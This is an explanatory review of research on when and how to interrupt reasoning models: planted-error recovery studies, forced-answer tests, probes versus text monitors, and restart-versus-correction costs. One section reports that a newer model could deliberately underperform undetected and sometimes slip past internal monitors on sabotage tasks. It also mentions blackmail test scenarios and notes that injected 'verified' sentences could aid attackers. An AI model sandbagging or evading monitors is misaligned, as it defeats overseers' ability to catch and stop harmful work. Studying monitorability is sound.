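A model that answered at once did about as well as chance. When it was allowed to continue reasoning, it often recovered from the bad prefix, and more often when the prefix was short. This seems to favour stepping in early, but some of the decline with longer prefixes must come from question difficulty, because the questions that the original model still got wrong at 80% of the trace are probably harder than those it got wrong at 20%. The rates also aren't compared with how often the second model solves the same questions from scratch, which a person would need to know to choose between a handover and a restart.

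The models' own confidence was little help in spotting bad runs. As the trace went on, they put increasing probability on their current choice, whether it was right or wrong. On GPQA Diamond, they were typically 5–15 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones before the end of the trace, but with the full trace the difference nearly vanished in every model except Qwen3-8B.

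### When stepping in is worth the cost

A reader should interrupt when the expected gain over letting the model continue exceeds the cost in tokens and attention. If a right answer is worth $b$, the condition is

$$b\,\bigl[V_{\text{new}} - V(p)\bigr] > c_{\text{tokens}} + c_{\text{attention}},$$

where $V_{\text{new}}$ is the chance of success after the interruption. For a restart, this is the success rate from scratch. For a correction, it is the chance of success from the prefix with the correction added, which is harder to know in advance.

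Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 60% of the time from scratch. A full run takes 10,000 tokens, and the user suspects that the current run has gone wrong after 4,000. Of 20 continuations from the current prefix, 7 reach the right answer, so the estimated $V$ is 35%. A right answer is worth $10, a million tokens cost $10, and restarting takes $1 worth of the user's attention.

The expected gain from a restart is 10 × (0.60 − 0.35), or 2.50 dollars. Finishing takes 10,000 tokens after a restart and 6,000 without one, so restarting costs 4 cents more in tokens. The user's attention adds 1 dollar, for a total of 1.04 dollars. This is less than the expected gain, so the user should restart. Attention accounts for nearly all of the cost, as it probably does whenever a person is watching a short run.

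The 35% is quite uncertain because it comes from only 20 samples. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions in small samples, runs from 18% to 57%. The user can be fairly sure that the present prefix is worse than a fresh start if the 60% is known exactly, but not if it is also an estimate from 20 runs, because an approximate interval for the difference then runs from −5 to +55 percentage points.

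The prefix could also be worse than a fresh start but not bad enough to justify a restart. At these prices, restarting pays only if $V$ is below about 50%, and the interval extends above that. Someone who began with no opinion about $V$ should now think it about 90% likely to be below 50%. That is enough to justify restarting when 10 dollars are at stake, though a researcher would want more evidence before publishing. With 128 samples and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 27–44%, which would settle the choice in favor of restarting.

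Sampling is impractical for making this decision in everyday use. Twenty continuations of 6,000 tokens cost 1.20 dollars, which is more than restarting would cost. Someone also has to know which seven answers are right. A programmer with good tests may be able to check, but a person who asked because they didn't know the answer can only see how much the continuations agree. Bachmann and colleagues also measured this agreement and found that wrong answers could be as stable as right ones from early in a trace.

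Even so, the rule helps with the disagreement between the two Claude Code guides over whether to wait. Waiting leaves the average $V$ unchanged but gives the user information. Suppose that in the next thousand tokens the model has a 25% chance of retracting its mistake, which would raise $V$ to 80%, and a 75% chance of building on it, which would lower $V$ to 20%. The average is still 35%. Restarting now succeeds 60% of the time. Waiting, then restarting only if the model hasn't retracted the mistake, succeeds 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65% of the time. A short wait is therefore better here, as long as the extra reading takes little time and the agent isn't about to do something irreversible.

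### Whether the text shows what the model has settled on

The user in that example has to be able to tell from the text which way the run has gone. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, tested a version of this assumption. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace:

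- A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text.
- A forced answer, as in the trajectory study.
- A monitor, in this case Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the question and the text so far and could decline to name an answer.

If the probe or the forced answer predicts the final choice well before the monitor can, the model already contained information that had not yet appeared in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall.

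On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the first line of the trace, while the monitor took much longer to reach similar accuracy. According to *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, the best probe averaged 88% accuracy over all positions in the trace. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe had more than 90% confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final choice before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

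On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. The researchers measured the gap between how the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed over the trace, where zero means they rose in step. For DeepSeek-R1, this gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so the conclusion that hard questions produce faithful reasoning rests mainly on DeepSeek-R1. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap on MMLU-Redux, presumably because the same questions were harder for them.

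"Performative" can suggest deception, but Goodfire says that it does not mean to accuse the models of that. An answer that the probe can predict may also still change. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option, but the model switched to another after its reasoning identified that the question concerned a newer version of the language. Reasoning text that usually doesn't change the answer may therefore still work as a check on it.

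The researchers' early-stopping test gives an idea of how much that check contributes. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives a saving of up to 80%.) On GPQA Diamond, the same rule saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. Most, but not all, of the later text on the easy questions was therefore unnecessary.

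Expressions such as "Wait" are a better guide to the model's uncertainty than the rest of the text, but they are not very reliable. Boppana and colleagues state that changes of course in the text occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe also shifts, but their own counts show a weaker link. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the monitor found 0.020 changes of course per step when the probe was confident throughout, and 0.045 otherwise. A "Wait" therefore makes real uncertainty more likely, but many appear when the probe's prediction is firm. These expressions tended to follow a shift in the probe in some settings and precede it in others, and the pattern changed with the researchers' choice of thresholds.

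### Judging by the text alone

The gap may be growing for users of the newest closed models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that most of the leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable" and that longer reasoning made them more so. It defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated or relied on a hint.

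Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

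OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The findings don't measure whether a person can spot an honest slip like "33 + 20 = 53", which there is no reason to conceal, but they bear more directly on interruptions for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that reads whole runs, including the chain of thought, and alerts people who can stop the work. If the trace leaves out the incriminating part, the monitor has less to act on and may never alert them.

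Someone who sees only the text can often tell that a line is wrong, but not how likely the model is to recover from it. On an easy question, the model may have settled on its answer before the mistake appeared, so correcting the line could change the explanation but not the answer. On a hard question, the answer depends more on the written steps, so a correction is more likely to change it. A reader who can copy the conversation can also run a quick check by asking for an immediate answer in the copy. If that answer is wrong, the model has not yet fixed the problem, though it might with more time.

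## Planted-error experiments: whether models recover unaided

Researchers plant errors in reasoning traces to measure how often models correct them without help. Because they choose the faulty text, they know where it is and can test many models on the same kind of error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models' own mistakes would be closer to everyday use, but such mistakes are hard to detect and even to define.

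### How to plant an error

In the counting problem, where the right answer is 47, an experiment might go like this:

1. Run the model many times without interference and record how often it answers 47.
2. Put "33 + 20 = 53" into the trace, either at the very start or after some of the model's own reasoning.
3. Leave the trace open so that the model can go on reasoning, and sample several continuations.
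4. Compare the share of right answers with that of the untouched runs.

The damage from planted text $e$ is the fall in the chance of success, $V(p) - V(p+e)$, where $p$ is the prefix before it. Suppose 90 of 100 runs from the untouched prefix reach the correct answer, 47, and 75 of 100 do so after the planted line. The error lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the model still recovers in most runs.

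A model can get past an error without correcting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes, using a biology example in which the planted step claims that the Golgi apparatus is the cell's main site of energy production. The model may adopt the claim and answer accordingly, object that energy production happens in mitochondria, or carry on reasoning about mitochondria as if the claim weren't there. Most of the experiments below score only the final answer, so objecting to the error and ignoring it both count as recovery. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often give the right answer even though the planted error has corrupted the trace. A reader watching such a run would see an uncorrected mistake and might interrupt unnecessarily.

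### Long diversions and single wrong steps

Yang and colleagues planted whole passages of reasoning, which they call unhelpful thoughts. They used questions in mathematics, science and coding, and four kinds of thought:

| Kind of thought | What it contains | A version for the counting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler with no content | "Let me break this down step by step" |
| Irrelevant | A solution to another question | An explanation of photosynthesis |
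| Misdirecting | A solution to a slightly changed question | A count that runs to 200 and gives 93 |
| Incorrect | A faulty solution to the right question | A sum of 33 and 20 that gives 53 |

The uninformative thoughts were written by hand, and the others were taken from models. The incorrect ones came from a very small model that makes many mistakes.

The main subjects were five R1-Distill models, smaller open-weight models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They range from 7 billion (7B) to 70 billion (70B) parameters, the values a model learns in training. When the researchers showed them a thought and asked about it, the models recognized most of the uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting ones, and the larger models were more accurate. They were poor at recognizing incorrect thoughts, and were worse at judging a faulty solution than at solving the same question from scratch.

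The researchers then put the same thoughts at the start of the models' own traces. Accuracy fell with every kind of thought, and it fell most with irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, a loss that would take a model from 80% of questions correct to about 6%.

A model that recognizes an irrelevant thought therefore may not recover from it. The recognition test may also somewhat overstate how well models notice bad thoughts, because it includes a hint about what to look for that they don't get while writing a trace. For an irrelevant thought, the models are asked whether the passage solves the given question or a different one.

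Yang and colleagues read 30 failures and 30 successes from the 70B model, all from runs with a short irrelevant thought planted in the trace. Of the 30 failures, the model continued with the irrelevant topic in 28. In 29, it re-examined its reasoning at least once, but only to check some detail of the wrong problem. Among the successes, the model detected during the trace that it was off the question in 16 cases, returned to the question only in its response in nine, and got the right answer by chance in five.

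Von Recum and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion with smaller disturbances. They took correct traces from nine open-weight models, cut each one at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes at the cut:

- Two changes were benign: a correct next step from another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
- Two added noise: random characters scattered through the latest step, or a paragraph from Wikipedia in its place.
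- Three were adversarial: a wrong next step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of an unrelated trace in place of the latest step.

Each model then continued from its own altered trace eight times. The researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right. They repeated this on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, for almost three million traces in all.

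Most models recovered nearly every time, whatever the change. After one wrong step planted 30% of the way through a logic trace, eight of the nine models gave the right answer in 94% to almost 100% of runs. The smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did so in 63%. The researchers also planted up to five wrong steps, letting the model write a paragraph of its own reasoning between them. After five, QwQ-32B was still right 99% of the time and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 85% of the time. The 1.5B model was right 46% of the time.

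These rates may be somewhat too high, because a language model wrote the wrong steps on request, and at least one of them is actually correct, so there is no error to recover from. In the paper's example, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number $N$ produces a number that is 12 less than nine times $N$. The supposedly wrong step sets up the equation $500 + N = 9N - 12$, which is correct and gives $N = 64$.

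An error in the other direction affects the weakest models' results. Von Recum and colleagues attribute every failure to their changes because every model had already solved every problem. But a model that has solved a problem once may fail it the next time without any interference, so some of the 1.5B model's failures would probably have happened anyway.

Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between the two studies. They differ much more in the text they plant. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the trace is still mostly the model's own sound reasoning after a wrong step is inserted. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the planted thought is the whole trace so far, so the model has no earlier reasoning to return to. Von Recum and colleagues criticize that design as less realistic and closer to an attack through the prompt. Their criticism is fair when the planted text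 is a sudden passage on photosynthesis, but a misdirecting thought is more realistic because it resembles what happens when a model misreads a question and works on the wrong one for the next thousand tokens.

### A wrong result after sound working

A small change can also do serious harm if it alters a result the model has little reason to doubt. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, changed one to six digits in the stated results, and presented the traces to models as the models' own "previous thought". They put each trace in the user's prompt instead of altering a running trace, so they could also test closed models.

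In one case, the altered trace gave a product for 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 that was too large by exactly one million. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and got every partial sum right until the last line, where it added 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180 and wrote down the altered total instead of the correct one. The two totals differ by less than one part in a hundred million, so a rough check would not have caught the error.

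To score how far a model gives in, Cui and colleagues use

$$r = \frac{D_T}{2D_T - D_C},$$

where $D_T$ is the number of digits they changed and $D_C$ is the number of changed digits that the model copied. The score is 1 if the model copies them all, but 0.5, not 0, if it copies none. An average of 0.67 therefore sounds worse than it is. When the researchers have changed only one digit, it means that the model copied the false result in a third of cases.

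When researchers changed one digit in a word problem, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67, and o3-mini scored 0.5. In some prompts, they then warned the models that the earlier thinking was wrong and should be ignored. Kimi and Doubao still copied the false result every time, and o3-mini, which had resisted without a warning, did worse with one. DeepSeek-R1 resisted fully only when the researchers also started its answer with a statement that its earlier thinking was incorrect.

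The test set had only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 apparently gave no final answer to three of them, so these scores are rough. Models caught larger alterations more often, which is a more useful finding than the scores. One model noticed that its own total was $3,000 away from the total in the trace and kept its own. Models seem to check whether a number is plausible more readily than whether it is exact. If so, a model that would immediately reject an absurd step still can't be relied on to catch a slip in the seventh digit.

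### Where the text goes

In their recoverability test, Li and Goyal inserted a distraction at the start of a model's trace or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of it. The distraction was the opening fifth of the same model's trace for a different question, introduced with "Wait. Let me think" so that it looked like a change of mind. For the main comparison in mathematics, they used 200 questions that all 15 of their open-weight models had answered correctly in eight out of eight attempts, so nearly every failure must come from the distraction.

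On average, the models recovered 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. Individual models ranged from 29.3% to 98.4% in mathematics. Recovery was worst when the distraction came at the very start.

Five models appear both here and in von Recum and colleagues' test of repeated errors, so the effects of the two disturbances can be compared on the same models. The last column gives results from a further experiment, in which Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace and put the distraction after it.

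| Model | One wrong step at 30% | Distraction at 20% | Distraction at the start | At the start, opening paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 66.0% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 81.5% | 65.5% | 95.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 70.5% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 79.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% |

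The wrong-step figures are for logic and the others for mathematics, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ranges from recovering almost every time to failing in four runs out of five, depending on what the researchers planted and where. The studies disagree mainly because they gave the models different things to recover from.

When the model's opening paragraph was kept, average recovery from a distraction at the start rose from 56% to 85% across all 15 models. This is surprising, because the opening paragraph usually just restates the question, which is still in the prompt, and so adds no information. Li and Goyal suggest that the restatement anchors the later reasoning.

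The effect at other positions is harder to interpret. Li and Goyal report gains at most of them, but a trace that has run for 20% or more of its length should already contain its opening paragraph, so keeping that paragraph should change nothing. Yet some scores rose by more than 20 points, and at the 80% position 11 of the 15 models did worse. Something else may have differed between the two rounds of the experiment, so only the result at the start clearly tests the idea.

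The length of the distraction mattered less than its position. On a separate set of questions for each model, Li and Goyal doubled the distraction's length from a fifth of the other trace to two fifths. The average recovery rate over the first four positions fell only from 51% to 47%.

Von Recum and colleagues also found early changes more harmful, and one of their results suggests that models recovered less fully than the paper's summary implies. They inserted the opening of an unrelated trace 10% of the way through the models' reasoning on logic problems. Adding the word "Wait" after the insertion raised the share of problems on which models were robust by an average of 20.5 percentage points. The average share without "Wait" therefore can't have been above 79.5%, so these models also failed fairly often after an early, off-topic disturbance.

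### Problems that the model can already solve

The choice of problems favours recovery in both experiments. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, including the 1.5B model, so the problems were easy for the 32B models. Boppana and colleagues' results on recall questions suggest that a false line may have little effect on problems this easy.

Li and Goyal's second set of questions includes harder problems, ranging from those a model solved in all eight attempts to those it solved only once. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered from distractions 59% of the time on problems it had solved in all eight attempts, but only 16% of the time on problems it had solved once. Most of the other models show a similar pattern. To reach the right answer, a model has to notice the distraction and then solve the problem, and on a hard problem the second step may be less likely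 to succeed than the first.

Still, 16% is higher than the success rate of about 12.5% expected from scratch on a problem the model solves in one attempt out of eight. On such problems, 14 of the 15 models did better after a distraction than their solve rate would predict, with Qwen3-1.7B reaching 41%. The models probably did better because the distraction followed the opening of their one successful trace. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solve rate, but the result is a reason to be careful about restarting, since a good beginning to a hard problem can be worth keeping even after the reasoning has gone off track.

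### Which models recover

Von Recum and colleagues found larger models more robust. Yang and colleagues found the reverse for irrelevant thoughts cut to a tenth of their length, with their smallest model scoring 1.3 times as high as their largest. Two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues observed that the larger models tended more strongly to continue in line with the text in front of them. That would help when the text is mostly sound and needs a repair, but hurt when the model should abandon it.

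Benchmark scores don't predict recovery well either. Of Li and Goyal's 15 models, AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics average, 82.6%, but recovered from only 33.4% of distractions. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered from 98.4%. Someone who chose AM-Thinking-32B over Qwen3-1.7B for its scores would have a model that needs much more supervision when it goes off course, at least with disturbances of this kind.

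Li and Goyal traced some of the difference to training. They trained small models on traces from three teachers, using only traces with correct final answers. The models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B were about as accurate as the others but recovered less often, so they had picked up the weakness without seeing a failed solution. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems, then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points and their benchmark accuracy by only 5 to 8. According to Li and Goyal, this is probably because a model trained this way encounters its own failed attempts and is rewarded for recovering from them.

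*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that a model becomes better at recovering from misleading early reasoning when its training attempts start partway through its own wrong answers.

Models without reasoning training can recover too. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the solutions of ordinary language models and found some self-correction in every model it tested. On MATH-500, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B roughly matched an early version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B, so reasoning training may strengthen a tendency that large models already have.

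### What "Wait" does

Recovery often begins with an expression of doubt. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify each of the 20 sentences after a disturbance as doubting the earlier reasoning or not. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose immediately after a disturbance, most of all after noise and adversarial text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. If the same is true of natural mistakes, a reader who sees an error can wait a few sentences to see whether the model expresses doubt. If it hasn't by then, it probably won't in response to that error.

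Surprisingly, paraphrasing hurt accuracy more consistently than any other change in the study, even though it wasn't meant to add errors. It removed hesitations and self-corrections, leaving only about 7% of sentences expressing doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style.

None of this is strong evidence that doubt itself causes recovery. Traces that ended correctly contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't. The paraphrases also came from a different model and replaced the whole prefix, not just its hesitations. In a sample the researchers checked, 2% to 8% of the paraphrases were not equivalent to the original reasoning, depending on the subject.

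Adding an expression of doubt is a more direct test, and several studies have tried it:

- After a wrong step in a logic problem, von Recum and colleagues found that "Wait" improved robustness by less than one point. Most models were already close to 100%, so there was little left to gain.
- Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to their planted thoughts. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points after the others. For the two kinds that gained most, accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes did almost nothing.
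- *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. Most corrected it less often when it was in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which summarizes the results, adding "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average across 14 open models.

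The large effect in *Self-Correction Bench* is probably due to how rarely some of those models question their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* reports that models that saw little error correction in training seldom write words like "Wait" after their own errors, though they do when assessing someone else's. Reasoning models already write such words very often, so adding one more makes less difference. Expressing doubt also helps only when the doubt is about the actual mistake. The 70B model that checked its working on the wrong problem expressed doubt in nearly every failed trace, but about the details of that problem.

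"Wait", like "check your work", contains no information about the mistake, so a model that recovers when prompted with it already had the ability to do so. Where "Wait" restores only half of the lost accuracy, the model may need to be given a description of the mistake.

### What recovery costs

A model that recovers usually writes more. Von Recum and colleagues report that disturbances can lengthen a trace by more than 200%, but this figure comes mainly from the Wikipedia paragraphs. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote only 9–32% more than in their original traces, not counting the planted text. The other model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote 390% more after a wrong step and 404% more after a correct step from another model, so the error was evidently not the reason.

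For a run of 10,000 tokens, an increase of 9–32% is 900 to 3,200 extra tokens, which cost about one to three cents at the earlier restart example's price of 10 dollars per million tokens. Letting a model correct a single wrong step is therefore much cheaper than a dollar's worth of someone's attention, provided the model does correct it.

A shorter trace can be a bad sign. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models by 22–62% and also made it less accurate. In Cui and colleagues' experiments with altered results, models that accepted a false number often reasoned for much less time than they had originally needed to solve the problem, in some cases over 60% less. They seem to have checked the number quickly and stopped.

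### Mistakes that the model makes itself

Researchers plant errors in problems that the model can solve, but a model makes most of its own errors where it is weak. In the counting problem, a model that knows about the overlap will probably notice a planted "33 + 20 = 53". A model that writes the line itself may have forgotten the overlap or never thought of it, and then nothing in its reasoning would prompt a correction.

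Planted text may also have less influence than the model's own words. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or took from other traces had almost no effect on what the model did. Sentences with a similar meaning had larger effects when they came from repeatedly sampling the model's own reasoning at that point. If mathematical errors work the same way, a model may recover more easily from a planted mistake than from one it makes itself.

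Some experiments avoid this problem by starting from the model's own failures. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) had models continue from the first 15% of each wrong answer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by up to 27.5%, with the largest loss in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Adding "wait" and "however" did not help the models recover. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured a loss of 19.88 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on a subset of the same competition. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, that model had answered correctly 98.4% of the time after one planted wrong step.

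Part of this loss comes from selection. Some beginnings give a model a better chance of success than others, and failed runs will on average have the less promising ones, even if those contain no false statement. The beginnings of correct runs have the opposite effect, with gains of up to 20.2% in *Well Begun, Half Done*. The losses therefore show that the first part of a trace does much to determine success on hard problems, but not that the models failed to correct a particular mistake.

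*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) comes closer to finding where such runs go wrong. The researchers took failed traces by Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME, cut each at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the examples they show, the chance of success is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. The model could still have solved the problem until it wrote something from which it rarely recovered. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes what may follow such a drop. After committing early to a wrong step, the model tends to use its later reasoning to justify the error instead of revising it. The evidence for this is a reading of individual cases, which doesn't establish how often it happens.

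The planted-error experiments give someone watching a live run the most reason to expect unaided recovery when the model makes an isolated slip in the middle of otherwise sound reasoning, on a problem it can normally solve. They give much less reason to expect recovery from a misread question or a bad first plan.

These experiments also leave out the models that most people use. Except for the one by Cui and colleagues, who pasted traces into prompts, the main studies tested open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, nearly all released in 2025. Yang and colleagues wanted to include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had no access to their traces. The raw reasoning of newer closed models is also hidden. Their higher benchmark scores don't show how well they would recover from errors, because training can change recovery a great deal while barely changing those scores.

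## Correction experiments: what happens when someone steps in

The planted-error experiments suggest that a model is most likely to need help when it misreads the question or starts with a bad plan. Help can fail because the model doesn't use the new text, or because it uses the text but still can't finish the problem.

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest tests of whether models take up new text. Their main results cover the open-weight models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The problems came from GSM8K (500 school-level word problems), MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The researchers ran each AIME problem 16 times because the set is small, and every other problem once.

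### Demanding an answer, or a faster one

When the researchers cut a trace short and demanded an answer, accuracy mostly rose with the length of the trace, much as it did in Ballon and colleagues' forced-answer tests. But after early cuts on AIME and coding problems, the models sometimes kept reasoning in their answers, making them up to ten times as long as normal. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one example, a model filled its program's comments with abandoned ideas about shortest paths and twice wrote that it was stuck.

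A stricter cut, which also opened the answer in a fixed format, made mathematics answers shorter but less accurate. It changed little in coding, where the models could still reason in comments. The small Qwen3-1.7B sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is four, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. Asked for Caroline's age, the model gave the forced answer 12, then wrote an explanation and arrived at the correct answer, 24. Someone who read only the first number would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the problem.

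Asking a model to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but on AIME and LiveCodeBench it sometimes led the model to close its trace almost immediately. Wu and colleagues call this panic, which they define as using less than 1% of the remaining token allowance before reasoning stops. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs when hurried at the 30% point, but in only 4.6% when hurried at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B model (52.8% compared with 30.7%). Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and the researchers attribute up to 80% of the loss to panic.

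One of their examples concerns a lottery with 210 possible draws. GPT-OSS had correctly found that 115 of them win a prize. Only one wins the grand prize, so the chance of the grand prize, given any prize, is 1/115, and the problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, 116. After the request to hurry, the model closed its trace, wrote out the 115 again, simplified the fraction to 1/105 and answered 106. It had already done the hard part, and a brief check might have caught the slip. It is therefore better not to ask for speed in the same message as a correction. Hurrying a model at the 90% point can also increase the total tokens used, because some models spent more on responding to the request than they would have needed to finish.

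### Changing the question partway

Wu and colleagues created each update by altering a benchmark problem, letting the model start on the altered version, and then sending text that restored the original. In one altered problem, the model must find the least perimeter (22) of a triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length. The update shortens the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and changes the goal to the greatest perimeter (31). The model can reuse very little of its earlier work after a change like that, so these updates are more disruptive than most corrections of a single step.

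Accuracy fell by up to 60%, with the largest losses when the update came late. Many models read the update but did not accept it. In one coding problem, the update gave the range of a jury's scores for each band as 1 to $y$ instead of 0 to $y$. The model quoted the update, noted that the original problem gave the other range, and went back and forth between the two, even though its instructions had told it to expect updates. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% point to such self-doubt, though GPT-OSS showed little of it. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of 50.

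Some suspicion is reasonable, since a line that appears unannounced in the middle of a trace and contradicts the user's question could have come from anywhere. To address this, the researchers added a few sentences after the update, phrased as though the model had written them, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the accuracy loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the exact wording doesn't seem to matter. Qwen3-8B remained fragile on coding problems, and Qwen3-1.7B stayed well below its normal accuracy even on GSM8K.

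The added sentences contain no information about the problem, so a model that succeeds with them was already able to use the update but didn't. They are also untrue, because the model hasn't verified anything. Wu and colleagues tested only useful updates, but the same sentences would presumably also make a model more likely to trust a correction that is mistaken or comes from an attacker.

The researchers also tried closing the trace and sending the update as a new user message, which is closer to what commercial products allow. This did slightly worse than inserting the update in the trace with the added sentences, but better than inserting it without them. The comparison changes both the wording and the location, so it doesn't establish that the trace is the better location. Making clear who is speaking seems to help, and a user message does that by itself. Some of the remaining difference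 may come from training, since Qwen3 often broke its usual format after the new message.

Leakage, panic and self-doubt each occur in more than one family of models. All three also appeared in a rough test of GPT-5.4-Mini, a closed model. Because outsiders can't interrupt its hidden reasoning, the researchers switched that reasoning off and had the model write its thinking in the answer. This made the model much weaker than usual, so the test is only weak evidence of how it handles interruptions in normal use.

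### Whether an update is cheaper than a restart

Updating the model usually took fewer tokens in total than restarting it with the right question. For GPT-OSS on coding problems, the total never exceeded 110% of an uninterrupted run, even when the update came at the 90% point. Restarting at that point brings the total to 190%.

This saving is small in money terms. In the earlier restart example, a run of 10,000 tokens cost 10 cents. If the update comes at the 90% point and the total reaches 110% of the original length, the model has 2,000 tokens left to write, which cost 2 cents. A restart costs 10 cents, and the user has to write out the new requirement either way, so the update saves 8 cents. If a right answer is worth 10 dollars, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 10 cents, so updating is better only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.8 points compared with a restart. GPT-OSS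 may meet that condition on some tasks, but the losses that remained on AIME suggest that many models don't. Someone waiting for a slow coding run might still prefer the update because it saves time.

### Saying that a step is wrong, where it is, and what it should be

The updates changed the question. When the question is sound but the trace contains the mistaken step "33 + 20 = 53", a reader can say that there is a mistake somewhere, point to that line, or supply the correct step, "33 + 20 − 6 = 47". After a general warning, the model still has to find and fix the mistake. If the reader points to the line, the model only has to fix it, and if the reader supplies the correct step, the model only has to solve the rest of the problem.

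General warnings have a mixed record, since "Wait" restored at most about half of normal accuracy after the worst planted thoughts. Location matters because finding a mistake and fixing it are separate abilities. Before reasoning models were common, Tyen and colleagues reported that language models could fix an error once they knew where it was, but struggled to find the first error in a faulty solution. Their benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, asks a model to name the first wrong step. von Recum and colleagues later ran it on newer models, with these scores in per cent:

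| Model | Trained to reason | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | No | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
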